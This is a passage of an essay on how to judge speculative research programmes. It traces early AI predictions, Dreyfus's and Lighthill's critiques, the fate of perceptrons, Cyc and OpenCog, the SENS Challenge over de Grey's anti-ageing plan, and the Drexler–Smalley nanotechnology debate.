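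In 2014 Armstrong and colleagues judged the predictions in the Dartmouth proposal very wrong, because machines still could not do the tasks it listed. That is a little harsh, since the proposal promised only an advance. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon brought to the workshop a program called the Logic Theorist, which they had begun earlier and which went on to prove 38 of 52 theorems from a standard work on logic. The proposal's longer-term aims also look much better now than in 2014, since language models converse fluently and write much of the code for their successors. Its conjecture that intelligence can be described precisely enough for a machine to simulate it has done less well, because engineers can't say exactly what a neural network has learned, even though they can describe exactly how it learns.

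### Dreyfus and the first-step fallacy

Simon promised far more than the Dartmouth group had. In 1957 he said that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion, prove an important new theorem and write music that critics valued, and that most theories in psychology would be programs or statements about programs. *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (Dreyfus, 1965) compared these predictions with the results so far. Newell and Simon's chess program had lost in 35 moves to a ten-year-old beginner. One reviewer had praised a geometry program for finding a proof that the greatest mathematicians had missed for 2,000 years, but Dreyfus found the same proof attributed to Pappus, around AD 300. The program's creator had predicted in 1960 that within three years machines would be proving interesting theorems in number theory, but this had not happened. American government agencies had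 spent about $16 million on machine translation in ten years and had mainly learned how complicated language is.

Dreyfus saw the same pattern in each area. Researchers had early success with simple tasks or low-quality work on complex ones, then made large claims, and then progress stalled. He judged the failures against the researchers' own expectations, so they couldn't blame outsiders for being impatient.

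The AI researchers Edward Feigenbaum and Julian Feldman defined progress as "displacement toward the ultimate goal". Dreyfus (1972) replied in *What Computers Can't Do* that by this definition the first man to climb a tree could claim progress towards flight to the moon. He called this mistake the "fallacy of the successful first step", a phrase he credited to the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel. Bar-Hillel had worked on machine translation, where quick results in the first year convinced many people that a working system was close. He wrote that researchers had solved many problems, but only the simplest, and that the few remaining were very hard.

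Pointing out the fallacy does not show that a particular first step leads nowhere. A man in a tree and an engineer with a small rocket have both gained a little height. To tell them apart, an assessor needs a reason why only one method will go further.

Dreyfus offered such a reason. A chess player notices that a rook is undefended without checking every piece in turn, then works through possible moves. Dreyfus called the first activity "zeroing in" and the second "counting out", and argued that digital computers could only count out. He thought they also lacked people's ability to distinguish what is essential in a problem from what is not, and to leave an ambiguity unresolved until it matters. From this he derived expectations for four kinds of activity, and those expectations can now be checked.

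| Kind of activity | Examples | What Dreyfus expected of digital computers | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Association without meaning | Word-by-word translation | Success | Mechanical dictionaries already worked |
| Simple formal systems | Draughts, basic logic | Success | A program solved draughts completely in 2007 |
| Complex formal systems | Chess, Go, hard proofs | Very limited success | Programs beat the best players at chess in 1997 and Go in 2016, and now prove famous conjectures |
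| Informal activities | Understanding language, recognising distorted patterns | Failure | Neural networks on digital chips do both |

Armstrong and colleagues find that Dreyfus was often right about the obstacles for the right reasons, but failed to foresee that researchers would develop new methods to overcome them. They quote him as writing that the boundary "may be near", but he actually wrote that "the boundary is near". He allowed that machines of an entirely different, non-digital kind might succeed, and in the meantime he recommended that people and computers work together, which has proved to be good advice.

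A fair assessor in 1965 would have had good reasons to doubt Dreyfus, because he was a philosopher with no background in computing and the experts disagreed with him. The MIT mathematician Seymour Papert (1968) subtitled his reply, *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, "A Budget of Fallacies". He mocked Dreyfus for arguing that a computer-controlled arm could not move fast enough to play table tennis, which robots have since learned to do. Dreyfus had also written that no program could play even amateur chess, and in 1967 he lost a game to one. But he knew the field's publications well, and many of his claims were testable. Armstrong and colleagues think that AI researchers should at least have started to check whether the cycle of success, excitement and stalling was repeating.

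### Was symbolic AI degenerating?

Most of the researchers Dreyfus criticised worked on symbolic AI, which relies on hand-written rules and which Searle also criticised. In 1988 Dreyfus and his brother Stuart, an engineer, called it a perfect example of a degenerating programme in Lakatos's sense. *Making a Mind Versus Modeling the Brain* divides the history of symbolic AI into three periods of about ten years. Researchers first looked for general methods of search. From about 1965 they built programs for tiny artificial worlds, such as SHRDLU's world of coloured blocks, and hoped to enlarge these worlds until they resembled the real one. From about 1975 they faced the problem of giving a machine common sense, which they had been avoiding.

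Eugene Charniak's work at MIT shows why it was hard to make a program understand children's stories. *Why Symbolic AI Failed* (Dreyfus, 1998) discusses one of the stories he used. Janet plans to buy a kite for Jack's birthday, and Penny warns her that Jack already has a kite and will make her take it back. A four-year-old knows that "it" means the new kite, although the old one was mentioned last. A programmer could add a rule that people don't want two of the same thing, but the rule doesn't hold for marbles, biscuits or banknotes. Those exceptions have their own exceptions, such as a child who already has far too many marbles.

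Minsky once thought that about 100,000 facts would be enough for common sense, and predicted that researchers would substantially solve AI within a generation. By 1982 he was calling AI one of the hardest problems science had ever taken on. The change took up to fifteen years, since the book containing his prediction first appeared in 1967. Dreyfus and Dreyfus say his mood changed completely in five years, but they dated the prediction from a later printing.

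The charge of degeneration is fair to the attempt to write down common sense, but not to symbolic methods in general. Researchers working on common sense devised each new method in response to the failure of the last, and the promised extension to ordinary life never came. But programs with explicit rules did useful work in diagnosing blood diseases and analysing chemical compounds, where common sense matters little. The proof checkers that confirmed the recent results in mathematics also manipulate symbols by explicit rules.

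### What language models did to Dreyfus's case

Language models easily handle stories like the one about the kite, though nobody gave them a rule about birthday presents. Their success supports one of Dreyfus's main arguments and refutes another. He held that common sense is a skill built up from a vast number of cases, not a theory that someone could write down, and language models did acquire it from examples. But he also held that digital computers by their nature cannot tolerate ambiguity, and language models tolerate it while running on digital computers.

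His later claims are easier to defend. In a note in the 1972 book, he accepts that a sufficiently complex neural network might learn. In 1988 he and Stuart suspected that a network could not generalise as people do without human needs, emotions and something like a human body. Language models have no body, yet they generalise well enough to hold a conversation on almost any subject. A defender can still apply the argument about bodies to physical work, such as cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen, where machines are much less capable.

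Schuering and Schmid argue in *What Can Computers Do Now?* (2024) that Dreyfus's case has weakened but is not completely disproved. They consider systems that combine learning with explicit rules. A self-driving car that hits a pole to avoid a person seems to reason ethically, they say, but it only follows what its designers built in. In their view, such systems show abilities Dreyfus said computers could not have, but in an "almost imposter-type way". No result could refute this defence, just as no result could satisfy the demand that a machine "really" understand, but Dreyfus's table of activities was about performance.

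Schuering and Schmid also argue that developers cannot build a creative machine because they cannot explain how creativity works. That objection applies to hand-written rules, but developers don't need to explain a skill for a system to learn it. Chess and Go programs, for example, have played moves that surprised their own developers.

### The Lighthill review

In Britain, doubts about AI reached the people who paid for it. Brian Flowers, the head of the Science Research Council, which funded most university science, asked the applied mathematician James Lighthill to survey the field. Lighthill, in *Artificial Intelligence*, described the result as a lay person's view after two months of reading and discussion. He divided the research into three categories:

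- **A, advanced automation:** machines that replace people for specific industrial or military purposes.
- **B, building robots:** general-purpose work that was meant to form a bridge between the other two.
- **C, the central nervous system:** computer models that help to explain the brain and behaviour.

Lighthill respected the aims of A and C but thought B had failed. He blamed the "combinatorial explosion", the rapid growth in the number of possibilities a program must consider. A chess position has about 35 legal moves, so looking ahead four moves by each player means considering 35⁸, or more than two trillion, sequences. In a passage that Dreyfus quoted in The New York Review of Books in 1974, Lighthill found the work encouraging in highly specialised areas but said a general-purpose program seemed "as remote as ever".

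The council published the survey with responses from four scientists in the *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973). One was Donald Michie, whose Edinburgh laboratory built robots. Another, Christopher Longuet-Higgins, thought the main value of AI was what it could teach psychologists, and he proposed the name "cognitive science" for such studies. John McCarthy, in his *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"*, objected that Lighthill's categories left no place for what he considered the field's main scientific work, the study of problem solving in general, whether in machines or animals. He also pointed out that Lighthill named many authors but cited no specific papers.

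Even Dreyfus, who welcomed the conclusion, thought the reasoning was incomplete. He wrote that if the growing number of possibilities were the only obstacle, researchers could reply that better rules of thumb would soon prune them. He was right about this weakness, since pruning and faster hardware did overcome this obstacle in chess.

Lighthill also made a forecast that can be checked. According to *Lighthill report*, on Kris Yotam's wiki, he expected that over the next 25 years category A would become ordinary engineering, C would merge with psychology and neurobiology, and researchers would abandon B. An assessor in 1998 would have judged him largely right, because work on general intelligence was then out of fashion. The forecast looks much worse now that general-purpose systems are the centre of the field. It covered only 25 years, though, and anyone who took it to mean that general-purpose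 AI was a dead end was misled.

Public funding fell severely, although Lighthill's review was not the only cause. British AI research survived mainly in a few universities, including Edinburgh, Sussex and Essex. Large-scale funding returned in 1983, when the government started the Alvey programme in response to a Japanese plan for a new generation of computers. The review was a reasonable ground for refusing to build another expensive robot, but a poor one for letting experienced groups break up. A funder can order another machine later, but cannot quickly replace people who know the subject.

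### Neural networks

Neural networks had already lost most of their support by the time Lighthill wrote. In the late 1950s the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt built the perceptron, a simple network that learned to classify patterns by adjusting the strength of its connections. He saw no need to work out the rules of intelligent behaviour first, because he thought it was easier to build a system that could develop an ability than to specify the ability. He called the perceptron the first machine capable of having original ideas. In 1963 he announced a device that would listen to conversations and type them out, which was due that autumn but did not arrive.

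In 1969 Minsky and Papert published *Perceptrons*, which proved that networks with a single layer of adjustable connections have severe limits. One of their examples was parity, the task of telling whether an odd number of points is lit. The smallest version has two points. Suppose the network says "odd" when the total signal exceeds a threshold *t*, and the points contribute *w*₁ and *w*₂ when lit. It must then meet four conditions:

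- With neither point lit, the total is zero, so 0 ≤ *t*.
- With only the first lit, *w*₁ > *t*.
- With only the second lit, *w*₂ > *t*.
- With both lit, *w*₁ + *w*₂ ≤ *t*.

Adding the second and third conditions gives *w*₁ + *w*₂ > 2*t*, and 2*t* is at least *t* because *t* is not negative. This contradicts the last condition, so no choice of strengths works. Adding a "hidden" unit that responds only when both points are lit solves the problem. With a contribution of 1 from each point, −2 from the hidden unit and a threshold of one half, the network's output is correct for every input.

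Minsky and Papert had no such proof about networks with hidden units. They offered an "intuitive judgment" that extending the work to several layers would be sterile, and called for research to check this. Most readers assumed the question was already settled. Dreyfus and Dreyfus point out that Minsky and Papert ran a laboratory devoted to symbolic AI and were competing with the perceptron groups for money. Rosenblatt lost his funding, and by 1970 only a few researchers, among them Stephen Grossberg, James Anderson and Teuvo Kohonen, were still working on neural networks.

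A fair assessor in 1970 would have accepted the proof but not treated the intuition as a reason to stop. There was a practical case for moving most of the money elsewhere, because computers were too slow for useful networks while symbolic programs were solving logic puzzles. Dreyfus misjudged the line of research that eventually progressed furthest. In 1972 he called enthusiasm for perceptrons "a perfect illustration of the first step fallacy".

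Interest in neural networks returned in the 1980s, when researchers popularised backpropagation, an effective method for training hidden units. It works backwards from an error in the output to find how much each connection contributed, then adjusts them all. A two-volume book on such networks sold 6,000 copies on the day it went on sale. Dreyfus and Dreyfus welcomed the revival but thought the networks might only be "getting a deserved chance to fail". Interest fell again in the 1990s, when other statistical methods did as well with less trouble. Neural networks have dominated AI since 2012, when one built by Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton won a contest in recognising photographs with an error rate of about 15%, against 26% for the runner-up. That network learned from more than a million labelled pictures and ran on fast graphics chips, neither of which was available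 to Rosenblatt.

### Cyc

In 1984, while research on neural networks was recovering, Douglas Lenat began Cyc at a research consortium in Texas. The project aimed to write common sense into a computer by hand, which Minsky had tried and failed to do. Lenat's staff entered statements in formal logic, such as that plants eventually die. Lenat believed that a machine could not learn much by reading until it already knew a great deal, because writers leave out what everybody knows. He expected that after about ten years of manual entry, Cyc would understand enough to read for itself.

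This plan was easy to judge because it had a clear idea, an approximate date and a sign of success that outsiders could recognise. A fair assessor in 1984 could have called it unlikely to succeed but worth one serious attempt, because nobody had tried to write down common sense on such a scale and even a failure would have been informative.

Over four decades, Cyc's staff spent well over a thousand person-years on the project and entered millions of statements. Its owner, Cycorp, sold applications to companies and government agencies. The team also solved some real problems. Early on, for example, it stopped trying to keep all the knowledge consistent and divided it into contexts, so that vampires could exist in *Dracula* but not in a hospital database. But Cyc never reached the point where it could acquire most of its knowledge by reading instead of manual entry, and Cycorp published few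 results on public tests that would have let others measure its progress.

Language models have since acquired much of the same common sense by reading, without starting from hand-written facts. This refuted the belief, on which Cyc's schedule depended, that a machine needs such facts before it can learn by reading. Shortly before his death in 2023, Lenat proposed, with Gary Marcus, that Cyc could make language models more trustworthy by supplying explicit reasoning that people can check. That is a sensible use of Cyc, but it differs from the earlier aim of teaching a machine to read. In Lakatos's terms, the project kept its hard core but changed the predictions it drew from it.

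### OpenCog and Hyperon

OpenCog came from the community that adopted the name AGI. Ben Goertzel launched it in 2008 as free software that anyone could improve, after an earlier attempt he led, Webmind, ran out of money in 2001. Its core idea is that general intelligence needs several methods working on one shared store of knowledge. One component reasons with uncertain facts, another evolves small programs, and a third selects the items that deserve attention. A component that gets stuck should be able to use what the others have found.

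In 2006 Goertzel gave a talk called "Ten Years to a Positive Singularity (If We Really, Really Try)". Ten years later there was no singularity, but a supporter could say that the condition in the title had not been met, since OpenCog never had more than a small fraction of the money that large companies spent on neural networks. OpenCog's developers used it to control animals in virtual worlds, to analyse genetic data and as part of the software for Sophia, a talking robot. None of these uses showed that OpenCog's components together could do what separate programs could not, which was the project's distinctive claim.

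In the early 2020s Goertzel's group began to rebuild the system as OpenCog Hyperon, with a new programming language and a knowledge store that can be spread across many computers. The redesign may remove real technical obstacles. It also restarted the period over which progress can be judged, and Goertzel's argument that a partly built AGI would look unimpressive makes it even harder to tell slow success from failure. A fair assessor in 2008 could have supported a small trial of the central idea. For instance, researchers could have switched off the components one at a time and measured how much worse the others performed, without needing a budget like Google's.

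Today's AI agents also combine components, joining a language model to memory, search and tools. But they get most of their ability from one large trained network, and Goertzel did not expect general intelligence to be built that way.

### When to stop a programme

Critics of these programmes usually identified the obstacles correctly. Single-layer networks could not compute parity, and the number of possibilities to search grew exponentially with the size of the problem. The critics went wrong when they treated an obstacle to the current method as permanent. Stopping a programme is therefore safer if the funder records what the obstacle is and what would remove it. A funder who had written in 1970 that neural networks needed a way to train hidden units, and much faster computers, would have known to reconsider them in the 1980s.

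Neural networks survived because a handful of people kept working on them at very little cost. Ending a large project while supporting a few researchers who still believe in it protects the funder against both abandoning a good idea and spending heavily on a bad one. This approach would have suited symbolic AI in the 1980s as well as perceptrons in the 1970s. It costs more when a programme needs a large team to make any progress, as Cyc did. Lenat had expected Cyc to be learning by reading by the mid-1990s, so a funder could have stopped paying when it wasn't.

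These case histories don't show how often stalled programmes recover. Neural networks appear in every history of AI because they came back, but few people write about methods that researchers dropped in 1970 and never needed again. Large failures are easier to find than small ones because public projects such as the Human Brain Project leave budgets and reviews behind. Anyone who picks cases after the outcomes are known can find a neglected success to justify patience or an expensive failure to justify cuts. A better study would follow every AI project that one agency funded in a given year.

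Judging a research programme by its history requires deciding where one programme ends and another begins. Rosenblatt's perceptron and today's language models both learn by adjusting connections between simple units. If that makes them part of the same programme, the programme recovered after more than forty years. If the perceptron was a separate programme, its critics in 1969 were right about it, and a different programme later succeeded.

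## Expert panels and public contests

James Lighthill reviewed British AI research alone and as an outsider. Others have used a panel of judges, a prize or a public debate to try to settle whether a speculative programme was credible. In the 2000s, such programmes included Aubrey de Grey's plan to defeat ageing and K. Eric Drexler's plan to build objects molecule by molecule. Both plans depended on technology that did not exist, so nobody could test the finished product.

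### De Grey's plan

De Grey was a computer scientist who had taught himself biology and provided computer support for a genetics department at Cambridge. His plan, Strategies for Engineered Negligible Senescence (SENS), starts from the idea that metabolism, the chemistry that keeps a body alive, constantly causes damage, which does little harm for decades but eventually builds up enough to cause disease. De Grey proposed to leave metabolism alone and repair the damage from time to time. MIT Technology Review's *Undoing aging with molecular and cellular damage repair* compares this to keeping a vintage car running by dealing with rust and wear as they appear.

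The plan first listed nine kinds of damage. De Grey later reduced them to seven by merging the ageing of hormones and the immune system into the others (García-Barranquero and Pérez-González, 2025, *SENS vs. the hallmarks of aging*).

| Damage | Proposed repair |
|---|---|
| Cells die and the body does not replace them | Stem cells, growth factors and exercise |
| Mutations in the cell nucleus cause cancer | Delete the genes that let cancers keep dividing, and supply new stem cells about once a decade |
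| Mutations build up in mitochondria, which supply cells with energy | Put spare copies of 13 mitochondrial genes in the nucleus |
| Harmful cells stop dividing but do not die | Destroy them |
| Waste collects inside cells | Add enzymes from microbes that can digest it |
| Waste collects between cells | Help the immune system to clear it |
| Chemical links between proteins stiffen tissues | Break the links with drugs |

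De Grey thought the list was complete. He told GEN (2014), a biotechnology magazine, that researchers had found no new kind of damage in nearly a generation. He also didn't think the first treatments had to be perfect. If they gave people a few extra decades, those people might live to receive better ones, and so on indefinitely. In an essay from his time at Cambridge, he estimated that the treatments might be ready in mice in as little as a decade, given enough money, and in humans perhaps a couple of decades later.

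### A prize for proving him wrong

In February 2005 MIT's magazine Technology Review published a profile of de Grey, along with a column in which its editor, Jason Pontin, called him "a troll". Bionity's *De Grey Technology Review controversy* recounts that Pontin later admitted that neither piece had tried to disprove de Grey's ideas. He promised readers a critique by a working biogerontologist (a biologist who studies ageing). Several biogerontologists criticised SENS to him in private but would not do so in public.

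Pontin could think of two explanations: SENS was too silly to be worth a scientist's time, or scientists had rejected it without reading the details. To find out which was right, he announced the SENS Challenge in July 2005. *Technology Review Announces SENS Challenge*, a post on Fight Aging!, a blog that supports de Grey, quotes the terms. A molecular biologist working on ageing would win $20,000 for convincing independent referees that SENS was "so wrong that it is unworthy of learned debate". The magazine pledged half the money, and the other half came from the Methuselah Foundation, which de Grey had helped to found.

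That November, Huber Warner and 27 other biogerontologists rejected SENS outside the contest, writing in EMBO Reports that it was scientifically unrealistic. They accused de Grey of treating proposals that had no evidence as scientific ideas, and pointed out that none of his treatments had been shown to extend the life of any organism. A letter in Times Higher Education recommended that they claim the prize.

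De Grey (2005), in *Like it or not, life-extension research extends beyond biogerontology*, replied that his critics had confused engineering with science. He wrote that Henry Ford never warned customers that a car's parts stay still if someone pours burning petrol on them one at a time. He also claimed that other eminent scientists had refused to sign the article, and that many of them had attended his recent conference while none of the signatories had.

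The comparison with Ford shows why it was too strict to demand that a single SENS treatment lengthen life. If seven kinds of damage can each kill, repairing one may add little to life even if the whole plan is sound. But Ford could show customers a working car, and his engineers could test a carburettor on a bench. A SENS treatment can also be tested by itself, by checking whether it removes its own kind of damage without doing serious harm, and it would have been fair to demand such tests.

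### The case against SENS

The magazine received five submissions and ruled that three met its terms. It published these in June 2006 with de Grey's rebuttals and the challengers' responses.

Charles Mobbs argued that SENS treats the symptoms of ageing and not its causes, which he called "about the most brain-dead therapeutic approach imaginable". De Grey answered that SENS targets the damage that lies between the two. Metabolism causes this damage, which then leads to disease, so he regarded removing it as maintenance. Fight Aging!'s *Judge the SENS Challengers For Yourself* (2006) quotes both men. Mobbs's objection fails as a general rule, since doctors often help patients by removing something harmful without stopping whatever produces it. It would still apply to any treatment whose target returned faster than doctors could remove it.

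In *Stop Making SENS*, Bret Weinstein argued that a brain can hold only so many memories, and that natural selection would not have favoured much more capacity than our longest-lived ancestors needed. Nobody knows how a brain would cope with 300 or 500 years of experience, and SENS included nothing to help it. Weinstein also drew on the biologist George Williams's 1957 theory that natural selection favours genes that help the young even if they harm the old, so removing the harm may also remove the benefit. De Grey replied that these arguments showed at most that SENS would not defeat ageing completely, and that it would still deserve intense discussion if it gave middle-aged people a few more healthy decades. This is a good reply to the memory argument, which concerns extreme ages, but a weaker one to Williams's theory, under which even modest gains could have harmful side effects.

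The longest submission came from nine scientists. Estep, Kaeberlein and colleagues, in *Life Extension Pseudoscience and the SENS Plan*, examined several of the proposed repairs in detail. Their best example was the plan to prevent cancer. Chromosomes have protective ends called telomeres, which shorten as cells divide. About 90% of cancers avoid this limit with an enzyme, telomerase, that rebuilds the ends, and most of the rest use another method. De Grey wanted to delete the genes for both methods from a large fraction of the body's cells. Estep and colleagues made three objections:

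- Doctors would have to make several precise deletions in each of several trillion cells, and the best methods fell short by many orders of magnitude even in a dish.
- Mice without a working telomerase gene lived shorter lives once their telomeres were as short as human ones, and they got more of some cancers.
- One of the genes to be deleted seemed to help mobilise stem cells, on which the rest of the plan relied.

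De Grey had answered a similar complaint in EMBO Reports by saying that his plan had always dealt with such side effects, which the regular supply of new stem cells was meant to address. The plan also added another treatment that nobody had developed.

Estep and colleagues also disputed the claim that the list was complete. De Grey had ruled out mutations in the nucleus as a cause of ageing except where they lead to cancer. The researchers he cited for this had published several papers saying that such mutations probably did matter. If they were right, repairing the seven kinds of damage might not extend life at all. Later opinion has favoured the critics. The "hallmarks of aging", a list that many biologists now use, includes damage to the genome in general. But the hallmarks are a framework for research, and some biologists doubt that damage is the main driver of ageing.

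One of de Grey's predictions had already failed. He had bet the biochemist Bruce Ames that by October 2005 someone would have moved all 13 mitochondrial genes to the nucleus in cultured cells, but by mid-2006 nobody had reported doing so. Because the bet covered a single experimental step and had a deadline and a clear result, it was better evidence of how well de Grey could predict timing than most of what the two sides wrote about each other.

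### The charge of pseudoscience

Estep and colleagues went beyond saying that SENS would fail. They called it pseudoscience, and listed 20 features of pseudoscientific plans to extend life. The features fall into three groups:

- **The problem:** the proposer oversimplifies ageing, excludes possible causes without good evidence and claims that specific therapies can cure it.
- **The plan:** it presents untested methods as cures, misuses references, needs technology that doesn't exist, sets an aggressive timetable and uses the popular press to get around experts.
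- **The proposer:** he lacks relevant training, belittles opponents, accuses them of costing lives and challenges them to prove him wrong.

Estep and colleagues thought most or all of the features applied to SENS. Some of the features are good warnings, especially the misuse of references, which anyone can check. Others would also condemn respectable projects such as the Apollo programme, which had an aggressive timetable and needed technology that did not exist when it began. Features that describe the proposer are weak evidence about the plan, since a rude amateur can be right. Estep and colleagues allowed for some of this by saying that a few features alone prove nothing, except for the three most important, which amount to claiming a cure before there is evidence for one. De Grey's description of his work as a plan to "cure" ageing was pseudoscience by that rule, though the same experiments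 might not have been under a more modest title.

They also called the SENS Challenge a typical pseudoscientific demand to be proved wrong. De Grey found this odd alongside the accusation that he used the media to avoid expert criticism, because the contest had led his critics to publish their objections.

### The verdict

Pontin had trouble finding judges and did not announce the panel until March 2006. The judges were Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who later published predictions about AI with dates attached; Anita Goel, a physician who had founded the company Nanobiosym; Vikram Kumar, a pathologist and head of a software company; Nathan Myhrvold, Microsoft's former chief technology officer; and Craig Venter, who had led a private effort to sequence the human genome.

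The magazine announced the result on 11 July 2006 in *Is Defeating Aging Only a Dream?* No submission had met the terms, though all five judges thought Estep and colleagues had written the most eloquent one. Myhrvold, writing for the panel, placed SENS in a "middle ground of yet-to-be-tested ideas". He expected most of de Grey's claims to be wrong, but said the critics had not proved it and had been too quick to call names. Brooks doubted that the critics understood engineering. Venter agreed that the critics had not shown SENS to be unworthy of discussion, but added that "the proponents of SENS have not made a compelling case for it".

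Pontin nevertheless paid the magazine's $10,000 to Estep and colleagues, who gave it to the American Federation for Aging Research. Pontin told Live Science the money was his gift for "a fair and sincere effort". David Gobel of the Methuselah Foundation objected that the contest was meant to be won or lost, "and they lost". The foundation kept its half, and Pontin said a future winner could still collect the full $20,000.

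The critics rejected the verdict the same day in *Preston Estep et al. Dissent*, complaining that nobody on the panel had relevant expertise and that the judges had ignored their main evidence. They gave an example that readers could check. De Grey had written that their submission cited only one study with measurements at three or more ages, in which a certain kind of genetic change slowed as mice got older. According to Estep, the graphs show the change levelling off only in mice with an unusual mutation, while in normal mice it increased at every age. The submission had also cited a study of human twins of many ages.

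In Fight Aging!'s *Aubrey de Grey on the SENS Challenge Result*, de Grey argues that the SENS Challenge judges were bound to doubt SENS because its feasibility depends on details they had studied only briefly. He thinks their refusal to dismiss it despite those doubts made the critics' defeat even clearer. But if the judges knew too little for their doubts to count, their refusal to dismiss SENS shouldn't count for much either.

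### How the wording decided the result

Normally, whoever proposes a treatment has to show that it works. The SENS Challenge reversed this by asking critics to show that the plan did not even deserve discussion. The same evidence could have led to a different winner if Pontin had asked a different question.

| Question | Answer in 2006 | Who benefits |
|---|---|---|
| Is SENS so wrong that it is unworthy of learned debate? | Not shown | De Grey |
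| Has anyone shown that SENS would work? | No | The critics |
| Are any of its repairs worth testing? | Yes, and other scientists were already working on some | Both, in part |

The contest's format also made the first question hard to win. An entrant had to give a serious, learned argument against SENS and de Grey would write a serious reply, so the judges would then be reading a learned debate. A reader of the original announcement predicted that no sensible expert would "touch that offer with a ten foot pole".

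The judges raised the standard further. Myhrvold wrote in his summary that the critics had not proved SENS false, which the terms did not require. An idea can be unworthy of debate because its author misreports the evidence, even if nobody can prove that it will fail. Estep and colleagues had argued this and said they had not tried to show that SENS was demonstrably wrong. The panel could have ruled either way on the alleged misreporting, but its published summary did not address it.

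The Methuselah Foundation ran another, better designed contest, the Mprize, which was worth $3.5 million by 2006 and rewarded scientists who slowed or reversed ageing in mice. Entrants had to prove their claims, and the judges only had to establish how long the mice had lived. Judges of the later Brain Preservation Prize similarly assessed a physical result by inspecting preserved tissue. Such prizes can show that researchers have achieved an intermediate result, but not whether it will lead to the final goal.

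### Smalley's fingers

Drexler made his case for molecular assemblers in *Engines of Creation* (1986) and supported it with detailed calculations in *Nanosystems* (1992). His best-known opponent was Richard Smalley of Rice University, who had shared the 1996 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for discovering a football-shaped carbon molecule.

Smalley attacked the idea in Scientific American in September 2001. He first argued that an assembler placing a billion atoms a second would need about 19 million years to make 30 grams of material, so assemblers would be useful only if they could copy themselves. He then argued that they could not work at all. In a chemical reaction, perhaps a dozen neighbours affect each atom, and a machine would need a separate arm for every one to control the reaction fully. The arms are made of atoms too, so they would not all fit into the space. Smalley called this the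 problem of "fat fingers". Some atoms would also stick to the arm that moved them, which he called the problem of "sticky fingers". He considered both problems fundamental.

Drexler and several colleagues replied that nobody had proposed such fingers. The ribosome, the part of a cell that makes proteins, joins molecules in a precise order without gripping every atom. An assembler would similarly bring a reactive molecule to the right place, where ordinary chemical forces would complete the reaction.

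Chemical & Engineering News printed an exchange of letters between Drexler and Smalley in December 2003. By then Smalley accepted that enzymes and ribosomes do precise chemistry, and asked whether Drexler's machines would use them. He argued that if they did, they would need water and could not make materials such as steel or crystalline silicon, which living things never produce. If they didn't, Drexler had to name another equally precise kind of chemistry. Drexler answered that his factories would have no enzymes and no liquid. Machinery would carry each molecule to its place, and unwanted reactions would be rare because the wrong molecules would never meet. Smalley replied that pushing two molecules together is not enough to make them react as intended, because many atoms around them also have to move in the right way. He ended by accusing Drexler and his followers of having "scared our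 children" with stories of self-copying robots.

Drexler won the argument about fingers, because Smalley had refuted a design that was not Drexler's. Experiments also count against the broadest version of Smalley's claim. In 2003 Noriaki Oyabu and colleagues in Japan used a microscope tip to remove a single silicon atom from a surface and put another in its place, using only mechanical force. Smalley's later question was better, because a machine that builds diamond or steel needs a specific series of reactions, and tools that can perform each one billions of times and be restored after each use. Drexler had reasons to think such tools were possible, but he had not demonstrated a working set.

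### The National Research Council review

In 2003 the US Congress ordered a study of whether molecular self-assembly, in which molecules arrange themselves without a machine to position them, was a feasible way to make materials and devices at the molecular scale. A committee of the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, answered in 2006 as part of *A Matter of Size*, a review of the country's nanotechnology programme.

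The committee found that self-assembly was feasible for simple materials and devices, but thought it unlikely to be enough for complex products, because the chance of an error grows with the number of parts. If each part has a one-in-a-million chance of being misplaced, a product with a million parts comes out perfect about 37% of the time, and one with ten million parts about once in 22,000 attempts. A factory would need a far lower error rate, or some way to find and repair errors, as cells do when they copy DNA.

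The committee also considered Drexler's more ambitious proposals, and accepted that the calculations used established science. But it said nobody could yet reliably predict the range of reactions the proposed factories could perform, or their error rates, speed and energy efficiency. Nor could anyone predict which research would lead to systems much better than living ones. It therefore recommended funding experiments that researchers could link to the theoretical models and use to guide the long-term vision.

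This was a more useful answer than the SENS panel's, although both amounted to "not proved". The committee said which quantities were unknown, so that later experiments could reduce the uncertainty. It could also have set targets, such as an error rate that a laboratory would have to reach within ten years.

Researchers later carried out some of the experiments. From 2008 a British research council paid for Philip Moriarty's group at the University of Nottingham to investigate proposals for building diamond with a microscope tip. The group learned to flip pairs of atoms on a silicon surface by force alone, but did not build diamond structures. In 2013 David Leigh's group at the University of Manchester reported a small artificial machine that moved along a molecular track and joined amino acids in the order it reached them. It worked in liquid, made a chain only a few units long and was far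 slower than a ribosome. Other researchers learned to fold DNA into almost any shape.

Nobody has built an assembler, nearly three decades after Mark Gubrud guessed that it would take a few decades. The experiments show that people can position some molecules mechanically and that artificial machines can build in a specified sequence, but nobody has combined the two into a general method of manufacture. Most of the successes came from chemists and biologists who were not following Drexler's design, so the results are better evidence that his goal is possible than that his route to it would work.

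### What a panel can decide

A panel can find errors in a written proposal. It can check whether a graph shows what the author says it shows, whether a cited paper supports a claim, whether the proposal conflicts with known results, such as those from mice without telomerase, and whether a step is missing. These findings are useful even when they don't settle whether the goal is possible. An investor who learns that a plan needs gene therapy many orders of magnitude better than today's can watch for progress in gene therapy.

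A panel cannot establish by reading whether a technology will ever work. De Grey began his reply in EMBO Reports with Lord Kelvin, who said in 1895 that heavier-than-air flying machines were impossible. The example shows that an eminent scientist can be wrong about such questions, but not how often, since people remember the remark only because aeroplanes flew. The SENS panel had the same limitation, and biologists learned more about one part of the plan, clearing worn-out cells, from later experiments in mice than they would have from another year of argument.

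Judges are hard to choose because the people who know most about a small field usually support it or compete with it. Biogerontologists could read de Grey's references, but they might have lost money and standing if he succeeded. The scientists at his conferences were more likely to be sympathetic. Smalley was a leading advocate of a different kind of nanotechnology and wanted the public to trust it. Pontin avoided rivals by choosing outsiders, who had little to say about disputed data on mice.

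Splitting the question into parts would ease the problem. A gene therapy specialist can say how many cells current methods reach without having an opinion on whether ageing is curable, and a cancer biologist can judge the telomerase experiments. Outsiders such as Brooks could then decide whether the parts form a sensible engineering plan. Both sides could also agree beforehand on a few results that would count against them, as de Grey and Ames did with their bet.

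The argument over SENS did improve after the contest. Late in 2006 Warner published a new critique in *Rejuvenation Research*, which de Grey edited. In *SENS is hard, yes, but not too hard to try*, de Grey (2006) thanked him for raising the debate to "a proper level of measured discourse", but disagreed with his conclusion.

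## Animal and human trials of life extension and enhancement

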